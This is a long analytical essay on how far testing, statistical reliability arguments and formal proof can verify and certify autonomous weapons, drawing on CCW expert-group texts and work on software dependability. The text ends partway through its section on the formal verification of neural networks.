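# Verification and Certification of Autonomous Weapons: How Far Testing Can Cover Their Uses, and What States Can Share

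## What verification and certification of an autonomous weapon mean

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without intervention by a human operator. Since nobody approves each attack, confidence in the weapon has to rest largely on checks that engineers and officials carry out before its use. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, set up a Group of Governmental Experts to study autonomous weapons. In the UN's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the group noted that "verifiability and certification procedures covering all likely or intended use scenarios must be developed", and that the experience of applying them "should be shared".

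The demand is weaker in context than on its own. The sentence begins with "where feasible and appropriate" and makes sharing subject to "national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". The experts did not say who should develop the procedures, or who should share with whom. They also placed the sentence in a list of points they "noted", whereas they "affirmed" their guiding principles, and their only formal recommendation was to meet for another ten days in 2019. Negotiations continue. In November 2026, states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left its legal nature open, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

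The wording is also loose. "Verifiability" would normally mean that a system's design allows someone to check it, not that anyone has done so. The same UN report calls the corresponding stage in a weapon's life "testing, evaluation and certification" in one place and "testing and evaluation, verification and validation" in another. Whether anyone can meet the demand depends on what these terms mean.

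### Verification, validation and certification

States have come close to agreeing on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the GGE on LAWS, defines such a weapon as any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still meets the definition if a person sets the target parameters beforehand. Those parameters matter for testing because the people who set them also partly decide the conditions in which the weapon will operate.

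Engineers verify an autonomous weapon by checking whether it meets its written specification, and validate it by checking whether it does what its users need in its real setting. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give an example of a weapon that could pass verification but fail validation. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It can recognise a radar but cannot tell whether there are civilians nearby. Suppose its specification requires only that it find and hit a listed type of radar. Harpy could then pass every verification check and still be the wrong weapon to use against a radar on the edge of a town.

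Test and evaluation supplies evidence for both questions. Testers run the system under chosen conditions and judge its performance from the results. As Boulanin and Verbruggen point out, this reasoning is inductive. The testers infer from a sample of trials how the system will behave in cases they did not try, so the inference is only as good as the sample. Mathematical proof, the other route to verification, starts from a formal description of the system and can cover every case within that description, but the work required grows quickly with the system's complexity.

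Certification is a decision by an authorised body to formally declare that a system meets stated requirements for stated uses. The body needs test results to make this decision, but the results alone do not determine it. Armed forces sometimes deploy systems without good test results. The US Air Force, for example, deployed the MQ-1 Predator, a remotely piloted drone, although it had failed its operational test and evaluation.

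The "stated uses" make up the operating envelope, which is the range of targets, places, weather, duration and enemy action for which the body approves the system. Diplomats have concentrated on the part of the envelope that a commander can set. Under the 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, made similar suggestions in its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Technical Issues* (2015), including use only undersea or in other places without civilians. But commanders cannot set the weather or the enemy's behaviour, and both affect performance. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that automated target recognition deteriorated rapidly in bad weather and cluttered surroundings. An envelope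 that covers only what commanders can set therefore leaves out some of the conditions most likely to cause errors.

In arms control, verification instead means checking that the parties to a treaty comply with it. Under a ban on autonomous weapons, inspectors would want to know whether a given drone can attack without human command. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that they could hardly settle this by examining its software in advance, because armed forces would see the inspection as much too intrusive and could quickly upload a modified version even after a satisfactory one. He proposes that states instead keep secure records of each attack, which a treaty organisation could later check for evidence of human control.

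The 2018 demand concerns the engineers' kind of verification, but the two kinds partly overlap in practice. At the same session, some participants worried that outside verification of a state's weapon reviews could interfere in its national affairs. Altmann's remark about uploads also applies to certification, since a certificate based on tests of one software version offers little assurance about the next.

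### Four kinds of system

How long a test result stays useful depends on what can change after the test. Not all autonomous weapons rely on artificial intelligence, as Anews noted in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), and the simplest run on fixed rules that engineers wrote. Delegates in 2018 heard about an anti-tank artillery weapon that seems to belong in this group. A person selects the target area, and the warhead releases two munitions. Each munition scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors and destroys itself if it detects no target. Nobody can call the munitions back after release. According to the UN report, the weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states.

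Apart from wear and manufacturing faults, a weapon of this kind behaves in the field as it did on the test range. Old results stay useful as long as the targets and surroundings resemble those in the tests. If engineers change a rule, they can read the changed lines and work out which functions the change affects. They then repeat earlier tests to see whether anything that worked has stopped working, which is called regression testing.

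With machine learning, software learns to tell a tank from a bus from many examples rather than from a rule written by engineers. Training adjusts the software's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. If engineers freeze the model at that point, the fielded version is identical to the tested one, and the test results still apply to it. But those results support conclusions only about data similar to the test data, and engineers usually cannot tell from the internal numbers what the model will do with anything else. A difference between the data in training or testing and the data in use is called distribution shift. Snow, new camouflage or an unfamiliar make of truck could cause one even though the software has not changed. Users also cannot rely on the model to flag unfamiliar data. Gautam Shroff, chief scientist at Tata Consultancy Services, told the experts in 2018 that otherwise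 highly accurate deep-learning systems make glaring errors with a high degree of confidence.

Armed forces may also want to retrain a frozen model between missions, for instance to recognize a new enemy vehicle. Retraining can change numbers that the model uses for many kinds of target, so an update that improves recognition of the new vehicle can worsen recognition of an old one. Each retraining therefore produces a model that the earlier tests did not cover. Testers can at least repeat their tests between missions, if the war allows time for it. The 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS would have states review modifications with a "significant impact" on target identification, selection and engagement. That threshold is hard to apply to a retrained model, because engineers may have to repeat the tests to find out how significant the change was.

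A model that learns in use leaves no pause for retesting, because its behaviour changes with the data it receives after fielding, possibly in the middle of a mission. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe this as an automatic and partial reprogramming of the system, after which testers would have to evaluate its performance again each time. In 2017 they knew of no reliable method for doing so. Two copies of the same weapon could also come to behave differently as they received different data, so that a test result for one would no longer hold for the other.

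Delegates in 2018 asked whether a self-learning weapon would need a new review each time it changed itself, but the chair's summary of the discussion contains no answer. The GGE on LAWS gave a partial answer in a 2025 draft, under which states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Read narrowly, this would stop a weapon from widening its search area but still allow it to adjust how it recognises a tank, which would undermine earlier test results just as much.

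These categories describe software components, and one weapon may combine several types. Pascale Fung, an AI researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, suggested to the 2018 group that a hybrid of rules and machine learning could suit military use. For example, a trained model might identify vehicles while fixed rules limit where the weapon may fire. Test results for the rules would stay valid longer than those for the model.

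### Possible, likely and intended uses

The word "all" in the 2018 sentence is also hard, because much depends on which scenarios it covers. The Harpy NG, a later version of Harpy, is an example. It can loiter for nine hours. It flies to a predetermined area, switches on a seeker that searches for radars, and may rank what it finds by pre-programmed rules. If the preferred targets are missing, it is supposed to move on to secondary ones. Suppose an army buys such a munition to destroy two types of air-defence radar in an empty stretch of desert.

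The intended scenarios are the ones the army writes down: those two types of radar, in that desert, for up to nine hours, in weather fit for flying.

The likely scenarios are those that a competent planner would expect once a war began, and they only partly overlap with the intended uses. Radar crews may switch off their transmitters when they suspect an attack, set out decoys that emit the same signal, or move a radar next to a village. A nearby airfield may run a civilian radar with similar emissions. The front may shift, and a commander who is short of munitions may send the weapon over farmland. The army intended none of this. Some intended uses, on the other hand, are unlikely. If the enemy owns only a few radars of the second type and keeps them in storage, the weapon may never attack one, even though the specification includes such an attack.

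Testing all possible scenarios would mean testing every combination of events, such as a sandstorm, a jammed satellite signal and a seeker damaged at launch within the same hour. As a system reacts to more features of its surroundings and has more options, the number of possible inputs and internal states grows very fast, which engineers call the state-space explosion. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that people cannot foresee every combination that might lead to a failure, and that the realistic task is to choose a representative set of scenarios. The 2018 group did not ask for all possible scenarios, so the impossibility of testing them all does not by itself show that its demand cannot be met.

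The word "or" causes trouble under either reading. If it lets a state choose, the state can satisfy the demand by writing down a narrow intended use and testing only that. If the procedures must cover both sets, which seems the more natural reading, someone also has to estimate what is likely. That estimate depends partly on the enemy, who has every reason to look for conditions that the testers left out. For example, once a decoy that nobody expected in peacetime has worked, the enemy is likely to use it again.

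Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross, writing in a collection from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), tied the lawfulness of a weapon to all circumstances of its "intended and expected" use. This wording covers both kinds of use, whereas "or" could be read as requiring only one. The testing provision in the 2025 draft refers only to "expected use".

Limiting the conditions in which a weapon may be used, known as its operating envelope, can reduce the testing needed. If the army's certificate excludes use on farmland, testers can leave farmland out, provided that commanders respect the limit under pressure. The certificate cannot exclude decoys in the same way, because the enemy decides whether to use them.

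### What the law needs from a test

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, and they cannot transfer these duties to a machine. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at military objectives and combatants, and to spare civilians, civilian objects and fighters who are out of action, for example because they have surrendered. To do this, they need to know how often the weapon mistakes protected people or objects for targets in similar surroundings. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Trials can help estimate the harm by measuring the weapon's accuracy and the effects of its warhead, but people have to judge the military advantage case by case. The duty of precautions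 requires attackers to do everything feasible to confirm that the target is military, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A useful test would therefore show whether an operator can stop the weapon after launch and how the weapon compares with the alternatives. Jeffrey Thurnher, a military lawyer whom Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, holds that using an autonomous weapon could be unlawful if another available system would protect civilians better without loss of military advantage.

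These judgements have to remain valid for as long as the weapon is searching. Thurnher and another legal scholar, Michael Schmitt, argue that a person could fix the acceptable level of civilian harm before launch. That level would have to be conservative, and the armed forces might have to limit the weapon's time and area so that the assessment did not go out of date. In the UNODA collection, Davison described the hardest case, in which a mobile weapon searches a wide area for a long time without supervision or communication, and neither the commander who authorised the launch nor the operator who activated the weapon knows exactly where and when it will attack. Before launching a munition that can stay in the air for nine hours, a commander needs to know both how its seeker performed in tests and how much the scene below is likely to change between the launch and the dive.

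## Calculations of how much testing would be enough

A commander who asks how a weapon performed in tests will usually be told the number of trials and the number of failures. Even a record with no failures leaves some doubt, because a weapon that rarely fails may pass a short series of trials by luck. A simple calculation shows how many trials are needed to make this unlikely.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

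Testers first have to define a trial and a failure. A trial might be one encounter between the weapon and a vehicle, and a failure might be an attack on a vehicle that the weapon should have left alone. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. If p stays the same and the trials do not affect one another, the probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n.

The testers then choose the failure rate that they want to rule out. They ask for so many clean trials that a weapon with that rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing them, which means that (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

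n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. Testers therefore need 299 clean trials to claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. For small p the answer is close to 3/p, so a claim ten times as strict costs ten times as many trials.

Engineers call this 95 per cent confidence. It means that a weapon that fails in at least 1 per cent of trials has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a 299-trial test. The probability that a weapon that has passed is good need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely the weapon was to be good before the test.

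The test also rejects many weapons that meet the standard. A weapon that fails once in 200 trials on average fails half as often as the 1-in-100 standard allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they lengthen the series to 473 trials. In either test, a manufacturer needs a weapon much better than the standard requires to pass reliably.

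It also matters whether an error rate is measured per vehicle or per flight, because a low rate per vehicle can mean a high rate per flight. If a munition examines 1,000 civilian vehicles during one flight and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly attacking each one, the chance that the flight ends in a wrongful attack is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5 per cent.

Testers can save trials by checking the results as they arrive. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a standard method from the 1940s, compares two hypotheses after every trial, such as that the weapon fails once in 1,000 trials or once in 100. A fixed programme that keeps the risks of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the weapon each below 5 per cent needs 628 trials, with up to two failures allowed. Under Wald's rule, with risks of about the same size, testers could accept the weapon after 326 trials without a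 failure. One failure would add about 255 trials, and a second failure within the first 185 or so would end the test with a rejection. The method can cut the number of trials by about half, which helps when hundreds are needed but makes little difference if the requirement runs to millions.

Testers have to fix the stopping rule in advance. If a manufacturer repeats the 299-trial test until the weapon passes, a weapon that fails on average once in 100 trials will more likely than not pass by the fourteenth attempt.

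### Many conditions at once

The calculation so far covers only one set of conditions. The performance of a weapon that recognises vehicles might depend on eight factors: the type of target, the terrain, the time of day, the angle of approach, the weather, camouflage, decoys and jamming. If testers divide each factor into five levels, such as five kinds of weather, they get 5^8 = 390,625 combinations. Running 299 trials for each combination would require about 117 million trials, which would take about 320 years at a thousand trials a day.

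Even with 117 million trials in total, some bad combinations would pass. If the weapon had a failure rate of 1 in 100 in 4,000 of the combinations, about 200 of those would pass every trial by chance. To keep the risk of passing even one bad combination below 5 per cent, testers would need up to 1,580 trials without a failure in each combination, or about 617 million in total. Eight factors with five levels each are only an illustration, but a ninth factor with five levels would multiply any of these totals by at least five.

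Testers could estimate an average failure rate without a separate result for every combination. If they drew 299 scenarios at random, in the proportions in which they expect them to occur, and the weapon passed every one, the result would validly support the claim that it fails less than once in 100 uses on average. This method needs few tests, but an average can hide a situation in which the weapon always fails. Suppose that the weapon always attacks the wrong object when it meets a certain decoy at dusk in fog, that this happens in 0.5 per cent of expected uses, and that the weapon never fails otherwise. It would meet the 1-in-100 standard and have a 22 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. The diplomats' phrase "all likely or intended use scenarios" seems to require more than an average.

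Narrowing the operating envelope is the most direct way to reduce the number of trials. If the certificate covers only one type of target, one terrain, one time of day and one angle of approach, only the weather, camouflage, decoys and jamming still vary. That leaves 5^4 = 625 combinations and 186,875 trials, or about six months' work at a thousand trials a day. Extending the certificate to each new terrain requires another 186,875 trials. Narrowing the envelope in this way also does not help with the four remaining factors, and the enemy controls the camouflage, decoys and jamming.

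### Testing pairs of conditions

Another method keeps all eight factors but does not test every combination of their settings. Many software faults appear whenever two particular settings occur together, whatever the other settings are. If a seeker fails in fog at dusk, any trial with both fog and dusk can reveal the fault, regardless of terrain or target type. Testers therefore look for a set of runs in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this property 2-coverage and the table of runs a covering array.

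Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, so there are 700 pairs of settings to cover. Each run sets all eight factors and so covers 28 of these pairs, which means at least 25 runs are necessary. 49 runs are enough, because a standard mathematical design covers all pairs for eight factors with seven levels each in that number. Testers can replace the sixth and seventh levels in this design with any of the five real ones, and it will still cover all 700 pairs. Mathematicians are still looking for the smallest possible designs, as in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025), but for a test programme most of the reduction comes from going from 390,625 combinations to a few dozen.

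The table shows the number of clean trials at 299 per combination.

| Test plan | Combinations | Clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of eight factors | 390,625 | 116,796,875 |
| Every combination of four factors, with the other four fixed | 625 | 186,875 |
| Every pair of settings for eight factors | 49 | 14,651 |
| Every pair of settings for four factors, with the other four fixed | 25 | 7,475 |

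The totals are low only if testing every pair of settings is enough. The decoy at dusk in fog combines three settings. Eight factors give 7,000 such triples, and 49 runs can cover at most 2,744 of them, which leaves more than 60 per cent untested. Research on conventional software suggests that testing all pairs would find about 70 per cent of faults, and testing all triples about 90 per cent. In the systems examined, testing all combinations of six settings would have found every fault. With five levels per factor, covering all triples takes at least 125 runs, and covering all combinations of six takes at least 15,625.

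These percentages probably do not carry over to a trained model. A fault in ordinary software is usually a wrong line of code that a particular combination of settings triggers every time. A trained model may fail on some foggy images and not on others for reasons that no list of factors captures. This is why the table keeps 299 trials per combination, whereas testers of ordinary software might run each combination once. Pairwise testing also assumes that the testers listed the right factors and that one sample of fog can represent all fog. A covering array combines only the factors it is given, so it will omit snow on the roof of a truck if the testers did not list it.

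### What engineers calculated for aircraft and cars

Civil aviation engineers faced the same calculation long before anyone applied machine learning to weapons. Regulators wanted critical airliner systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. This requirement is less extreme than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

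In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how much testing a similar requirement would need. They assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or an average of about ten billion hours between failures. A single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing once. With 10,000 units running side by side, the wait would still be 114 years. These are the most favourable figures, because a single failure gives little information about the rate. Under the formula for trials without failures, 95 per cent confidence would take about thirty billion hours of testing.

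Repairing faults during testing makes a system more reliable, but each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the system less, because testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often. Littlewood and Strigini applied a reliability growth model, which projects future improvement from past failures and repairs, to test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure; after 130, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment with six programs and found that removing only the last fault needed to reach the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

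Few people would demand that a weapon fail no more than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that makes a system less safe in itself also protects it from the enemy. If a state would accept one wrongful attack in 1,000 encounters, the aviation result does not apply, and completing 2,995 trials without a wrongful attack under one set of conditions is feasible. An autonomous weapon is harder to test than an airliner's computer mainly because it must be tested under more, and more varied, conditions.

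Obtaining and labelling test images is a bigger obstacle than computing speed. Butler and Finelli show that testers can confirm very low failure rates in a feasible time if the system rarely receives inputs in use and a computer can run through them quickly. A weapon's recognition software could meet these conditions if it were tested on recorded images. At ten images a second, a computer would need about 135 days to process 117 million. But someone would have to obtain that many distinct, realistic images and decide the right answer for each. Simulated images would be a cheaper substitute if they resembled real ones closely enough.

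*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the formula for clean trials to self-driving cars, counting each mile driven as a trial. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. More common failures are far easier to test for. To show the same for reported injuries, the fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months. At the time, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

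Engineers now treat such totals as a minimum. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December post to a mailing list about system safety, Ladkin (2025) complained that the RAND study mentions neither of the two 1993 papers. He also quoted his fellow engineer Phil Koopman, who called the study dated. Koopman was concerned that a car could meet the mileage target without being acceptably safe, since the calculation rests on assumptions that later work has questioned. This further weakens the case for relying on testing alone.

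### Comparison with human performance

Many people think, with good reason, that the standard should be human performance, because soldiers make mistakes too. Littlewood and Strigini accept this argument for robotic surgery. Human surgeons are known to fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the present risk. A later RAND study of cars reached a similar conclusion. According to the summary in Urbanism Next's *The Enemy of Good*, the sooner automated vehicles are on the road, the more lives will be saved, and waiting for large improvements could lead to many deaths. Courthouse News quoted the study's co-author David Groves as saying that developers could also use early deployment to improve the cars faster.

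But comparing a system with humans can take more testing than showing that it meets a fixed limit, because testers have to distinguish two rates that may be close together. Kalra and Paddock supposed that self-driving cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing this at 95 per cent confidence, a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

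The same formula gives a rough estimate for weapons. Suppose that soldiers attack the wrong vehicle in 5 per cent of encounters under certain conditions, and that a weapon does so in 4 per cent. Testers would need about 2,500 trials to show that the weapon is better. They could claim a failure rate below 5 per cent after only 59 trials without a failure, but a weapon with a 4 per cent failure rate would rarely get through that many without one.

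Kalra and Paddock suggest the easier question of whether the machine is at most slightly worse than people. If society tolerated cars up to 20 per cent worse than human drivers, and the cars were really 20 per cent better, their formula would give about 2.8 billion miles of testing, a quarter of the earlier figure. For weapons, this lower standard raises a legal problem as well as a moral one, because the duty of precautions may require attackers to use whichever available means would better protect civilians.

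Each of these comparisons also needs a reliable figure for human performance. The RAND paper warns that the rate for drivers is uncertain and changes over time. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. For soldiers, the figure would have to include the times they correctly held their fire, and armed forces are unlikely to have recorded most of these. Testers could instead have soldiers and the weapon judge the same scenes, but the comparison would leave out the fear and fatigue of combat.

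### Evidence from before the tests

The calculations so far assume that nothing is known about the weapon before it is tested. In practice, engineers know who built it, what methods the builders used and how earlier models performed. An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to take this knowledge into account, by stating a degree of belief, called a prior, before the tests and updating it with the results.

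Suppose an assessor considers only two possible failure rates for a weapon, one in 1,000 trials and one in 100. If she starts out thinking them equally likely, she needs 326 trials without a failure before her belief in the worse rate falls below 5 per cent. If she already gives the better rate a 90 per cent chance, she needs only 83. It therefore matters a good deal whether her initial confidence was justified, since she runs 243 fewer trials because of it.

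Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer with no useful prior knowledge, whom they represented by giving equal weight to all failure rates. If this observer has seen a system run for a period t₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further period t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so an observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first watch the system run that long without failing.

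They then asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand for a much shorter test to be enough. The test lasted 1,000 hours, and the requirement was a 50 per cent chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to put that chance at 46 per cent before the test began, and in others the figure was closer to 50 per cent. The test therefore added almost nothing to what the observer already believed.

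One source of a strong prior could be the record of the developer's method. If all n earlier products of a method met their targets, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method, the expected chance that the next product will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Justifying the 90 per cent in the example above would require eight earlier weapons built in the same way, all of which met the standard. Few developers of autonomous weapons could show such a record, and the ninth weapon might differ from the others in a way that matters. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

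Another source of evidence is close examination of the software itself. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) considers how to check assessments that a program contains no faults. Such an assessment can be reasonable for a short, fixed set of rules, and mathematical proof can support it, but it hardly suits a trained model that recognises targets. Perception systems will probably never be completely accurate, according to *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023), a review with a co-author from the US Army Research Laboratory. The assessor therefore has to estimate how often the model errs.

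Experience in other industries gives reason for caution about strong priors. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, slides for a June 2025 workshop, Strigini (2025) remarked that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, and that this need not involve bad faith. An assessor who uses a developer's analysis as her prior may also adopt its errors.

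Some engineers conclude that reliability requirements for software should be lower. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, questions whether the extreme requirements are necessary at all. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. That limit corresponds to 29,956 trials without a failure, which a determined testing programme can complete. Designers could apply the same principle to a weapon by adding a separate device that keeps it from firing outside a set area.

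### When war differs from the tests

Every figure in this section assumes that the trials resemble use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to calculate it for one environment from tests in another. A bridge that holds twice the expected weight in a test can be expected to bear the normal load. Software cannot be tested with a safety margin in this way, because it fails on particular combinations of events and not simply when the load gets too high. For example, a target-recognition model that copes with dense smoke may still fail in light rain.

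Distribution shift makes the assumption even harder to defend for trained models, and Ellis and colleagues see it as a particular problem for systems in contested environments. Testing models under new conditions can measure how much accuracy they lose in those conditions, but the formula does not account for untested ones.

In war, an enemy can choose some of the conditions a weapon meets. The weapon in the earlier example, which fails only when it meets a certain decoy at dusk in fog, had a failure rate of 0.5 per cent because testers expected that situation in 0.5 per cent of uses. An enemy who discovers the weakness can set out more decoys and move at dusk on foggy days. If the situation then makes up 30 per cent of encounters, the failure rate rises to 30 per cent, although the weapon has not changed. An average over expected conditions is a reasonable guide for weather, which does not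 react to the weapon, but for an enemy who can learn from each attack, a better guide is the failure rate in the worst conditions that enemy can bring about. Testers can search for such conditions, for example by employing a team to play the enemy. This may find serious weaknesses quickly, but the formula does not apply to the results, because the team picks its cases on purpose and not in the proportions of normal use.

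Trials must also be independent of one another. If testers fly past thirty trucks and count ten images of each, they have 300 results, but only thirty independent trials if the model gets all ten images of a truck right or all ten wrong. A record with no failures then supports a failure rate below 9.5 per cent instead of below 1 per cent. Running trials on one range, on one day or with one set of target vehicles can also reduce the number of independent trials, and readers cannot tell this from the total in a test report.

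Independence matters again when designers try to gain reliability by having several programs vote. If three programs each fail once in a million inputs and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testers could then measure each program's failure rate separately and calculate how often the vote would fail. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli report, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A truck under a good camouflage net would probably be hard for all three models in a weapon that used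 voting, especially if developers trained them on the same images. Testers would have to measure how often the models fail together, which requires the long test that voting was supposed to avoid.

### A system that learns in use

The formula also assumes that p stays the same from the first trial to the last use. A model that learns in use violates this assumption with every update, so the old version's failure-free trials do not count towards the 299 required for the new one.

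In the extreme case, the weapon updates itself after every engagement, so each version has at most one trial. With n = 1, the formula supports only the claim that the weapon fails less than 95 per cent of the time.

Most updates probably change little, so after a small one an assessor could use the old results as a prior instead of discarding them. She would then need some idea of how much harm an update can do. Littlewood and Strigini discuss this for ordinary repairs, where an engineer changes a few lines for a known reason. Even then, they saw no upper limit to the damage a bad repair could cause, and thought the only way to gain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. With a learning weapon, no engineer has chosen or examined the change. If the assessor nevertheless halved the weight of each old trial after every update, 299 trials would count as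 about nine after five updates, and she would have no evidence that one half was the right discount.

A more promising reply is to test the learning process. Testers could let many copies of the weapon each learn from a different simulated campaign, then examine how each copy behaves. If 299 copies all met the standard, the testers could claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one campaign in 100 produces a bad weapon. Butler and Finelli describe a similar procedure for systems whose failure rate changes over time. Testers put the system into a random state that it might have reached by a given point in a mission, try it on random inputs, and repeat this for every point of interest. Butler and Finelli note that this takes even more testing than a system with a constant failure rate needs. Each trial of the learning process consists of a whole campaign followed by a series of tests,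 so if each copy had to complete 299 tests, the 299 copies would require 89,401 tests in total.

The method also depends on whether the simulated campaigns resemble the real one. The enemy can influence what any weapon encounters. If the weapon learns in use rather than being frozen, the enemy can also influence how it changes, for instance by moving military trucks in civilian colours past its sensors for weeks before an attack.

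## Mathematical proof and run-time safeguards

Testers check only the inputs they try, however many trials they run. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, but only for requirements that someone can write as a formula. For a weapon, these are mostly limits on where and when it may act, and much less often on whom it may attack.

### Carrying a range of inputs through a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and a constant. In a very common type of unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, a positive total passes on unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Here is a network with one input x, two such units, a and b, and one output y:

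a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, 1 − x)

y = a + b

Suppose that x is a sensor reading between 0 and 1, that y is a steering command in degrees, and that the command must never exceed 1.5. A tester could try a million readings without finding a violation and not have tried the readings in between. An engineer who wants a proof puts the whole interval from 0 to 1 through the network. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1. Likewise, 1 − x lies between 0 and 1, and so does b. Therefore y must lie between 0 and 2.

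This range holds for every possible reading, but it is too wide to settle the question. The calculation allowed a and b to both equal 1, but a reaches 1 only when x is 1, and b only when x is 0. The engineer can get a tighter range by splitting the interval for x in half. For x between 0 and 0.5, a is always 0 and b lies between 0.5 and 1, so y lies between 0.5 and 1. For x between 0.5 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 and 1.5. These two calculations prove that the command never exceeds 1.5 for any of the infinitely many possible readings.

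Another method is to consider separately the cases in which each unit is on (passing its total along) or off (giving zero). In each case, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. For example, when x is above 0.5 and below 1, both units are on, so y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x, and the command stays below 1. This method becomes difficult with many units, because two units have at most four combinations of on and off, but 300 units have up to 2^300, a number with 91 digits.

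### The collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed that a program can often avoid most of these cases. They worked on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions and advises them to keep their course or turn left or right. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

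Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a requirement. If it can rule out every such input, the requirement holds. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise. Often, only about a tenth of the units needed splitting.

The team checked ten requirements, some on a single network and others on dozens, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved that the requirement held in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time on five. The recorded computing times total about ten days. Proving that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in one kind of encounter with an aircraft straight ahead took three and a half hours, while checking one requirement on a single network took fifty hours.

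Developers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out errors between the simulated cases. One counterexample, found when a proof failed, was an input for which a network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already pointed to this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A failed proof can therefore give engineers an exact case to repair.

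Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors do not guarantee a correct answer. The proofs are also limited to the advice the networks give. Showing that an aircraft following this advice avoids a collision would require a separate proof, because the outcome also depends on its sensors, its flight and the other pilot.

### How large a network can be

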